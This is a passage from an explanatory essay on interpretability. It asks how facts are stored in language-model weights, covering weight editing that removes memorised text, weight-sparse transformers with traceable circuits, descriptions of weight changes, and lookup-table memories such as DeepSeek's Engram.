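Facts therefore seem to depend more than reasoning does on directions that few texts use. The edit hardly affected common facts, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had either memorised such sums or used specialised directions for exact calculation. The second explanation would fit the finding that a small group of neurons does much of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B.

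Any damage to the weights might hurt performance most on tasks that need an exact answer, so the drop in performance alone does not prove that the deleted directions stored facts. But the researchers also found that activations from arithmetic and trivia questions lay more along the flat directions than activations from ordinary text did.

The researchers also tried singular value decomposition, which needs only the weights and splits a matrix into directions ordered by how strongly it amplifies them. Deleting the weakest directions reduced exact recitation of one set of passages from 99.9 to 3.0 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for the curvature method. On historical quotations, recitation fell to 17.5 per cent with singular value decomposition and 16.1 per cent with the curvature method. Most of the separation was therefore possible without data, although the researchers had used memorised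 passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to delete. Both methods find the part of the weights where rarely used information tends to be and remove much of it at once, but neither reveals what any passage or fact says.

### Training networks to be easier to read

Cryptographic results show that nobody can efficiently extract some kinds of information from a network's weights, even with the complete file. Making networks more readable from the start might avoid this problem.

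Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI in which nearly all weights are zero, by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For twenty simple tasks in Python code, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do each task. These circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

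One circuit predicts whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the text. The circuit needs nine weights. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that Gao and colleagues think someone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

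Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. But the circuit's components have hundreds of other connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit from the weights alone.

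Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They have also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with simple translations between their activations. When they changed the quotation mark type in the sparse model's activations and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark.

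*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models it examined could be explained individually, but this was not true of ordinary models such as Pythia 70M.

These experiments concern code syntax more than facts about the world. A sparse network that stored many birth years would still be subject to the counting limit, though the pattern of its connections could hold part of the information. For example, the choice of which one weight in a thousand is nonzero can encode about ten bits, almost enough to specify a year.

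### Describing a change in the weights

Reading what training changed in a model may be easier than reading everything the model stores. Dar and colleagues trained the top three layers of a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They subtracted the old weights from the new ones and projected the difference onto the vocabulary. This often produced words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", from which someone who didn't know the training task could have made a good guess at it. The words appeared in the matrices that take input from the residual stream, but not in those that write to it.

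*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains a model to describe changes to its own weights. If M is the original model and δ is the change further training made to its weights, the changed model is M + δ. The researchers train an adapter A, a small set of additional weights, so that M + δ + A answers questions about δ in ordinary language. The order of addition does not matter, so M + A is also an interpreter that can describe any change added to it.

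With this method, the analyst does not have to guess which texts would bring out the changed behaviour. But she still has to run the model, and the description comes from its activations. The description would therefore show that the network can use the change, but not that the change can be read from the weights alone.

### Networks with a separate memory

Engineers can also give a network an explicit place to store information. The differentiable neural computer, which DeepMind introduced in 2016, connected a neural network to a grid of memory cells. The network learned to write vectors to the grid and retrieve them later. This resembles the read-write memory that Gallistel thinks brains must have. But the network fills the grid while it works on a task, so the grid's contents are activations in the sense used here. The weights store only the procedure for using the memory.

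Memory layers, by contrast, keep a large store in the weights themselves. Training sets a list of keys and a list of values. To use the memory, the network compares a query q, computed from the residual stream, with the keys and returns a weighted mixture of the values that belong to the closest few:

y = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₖvₖ.

The shares s are larger for keys closer to q. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) made the search fast by building each key from two halves, so two lists of a thousand half-keys give a million combinations. A model with twelve layers and one such memory performed better than an ordinary model with twenty-four layers and ran twice as fast. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) replaced some MLP layers with memories containing millions of keys.

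Each lookup uses only a few values, so a fact could depend on far fewer weights than in an ordinary MLP layer. But q is an activation, so an analyst still has to run the earlier layers to find out which values the model retrieves about Popper.

DeepSeek's Engram, from January 2026, removes this obstacle. It selects rows of a table using only the last few tokens of the text. A fixed formula, called a hash function, scrambles the tokens' numbers into a row number:

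row = hash(last n tokens), a number below the size of the table.

*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) points out that the model can find its rows without searching the table. An analyst can likewise work out from the tokens which rows belong to "Karl Popper", without computing any activations.

The model does not always use what it retrieves. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes how the model compares the retrieved vector with the residual stream to calculate a gate, a number that scales the vector before the model adds it to the stream. If the vector doesn't fit the context, the gate suppresses it. The gates tend to open for multi-token names and fixed phrases, which are the local patterns that move into the table. The ordinary weights still have to determine whether a retrieved vector is relevant, combine it with the rest of the question and produce the answer. They can also store facts,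 since the design doesn't force facts into the table.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), DeepSeek's paper on the design, reports that enlarging the table from about 258,000 to ten million rows steadily reduced the model's loss without additional computation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a large model that now uses the design, with 196 billion parameters in two such memories. They use sequences of two, three and four tokens, with eight tables of about sixteen million rows for each length. Alibaba's Qwen team has studied similar tables in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026).

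Knowing a row's address does not make its contents readable, because the row is a vector that training has adjusted to suit the later layers, not text. Different phrases also share rows. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion possible pairs, or more than 600 for every row in a table of sixteen million, although most of those pairs never occur in real text. The eight tables differ in size, so two phrases that share a row in one table will usually have different rows in the others. A phrase is therefore identified by its combination of rows, though other phrases may also use each row, as in superposition.

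If "Karl Popper" takes two tokens, the rows for that pair in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash contain 4,096 numbers across the two memories. An analyst can copy all of them from the file, and could overwrite them without affecting most other names. But she doesn't know whether they encode Popper's birth year, or which numbers would change it to 1912.
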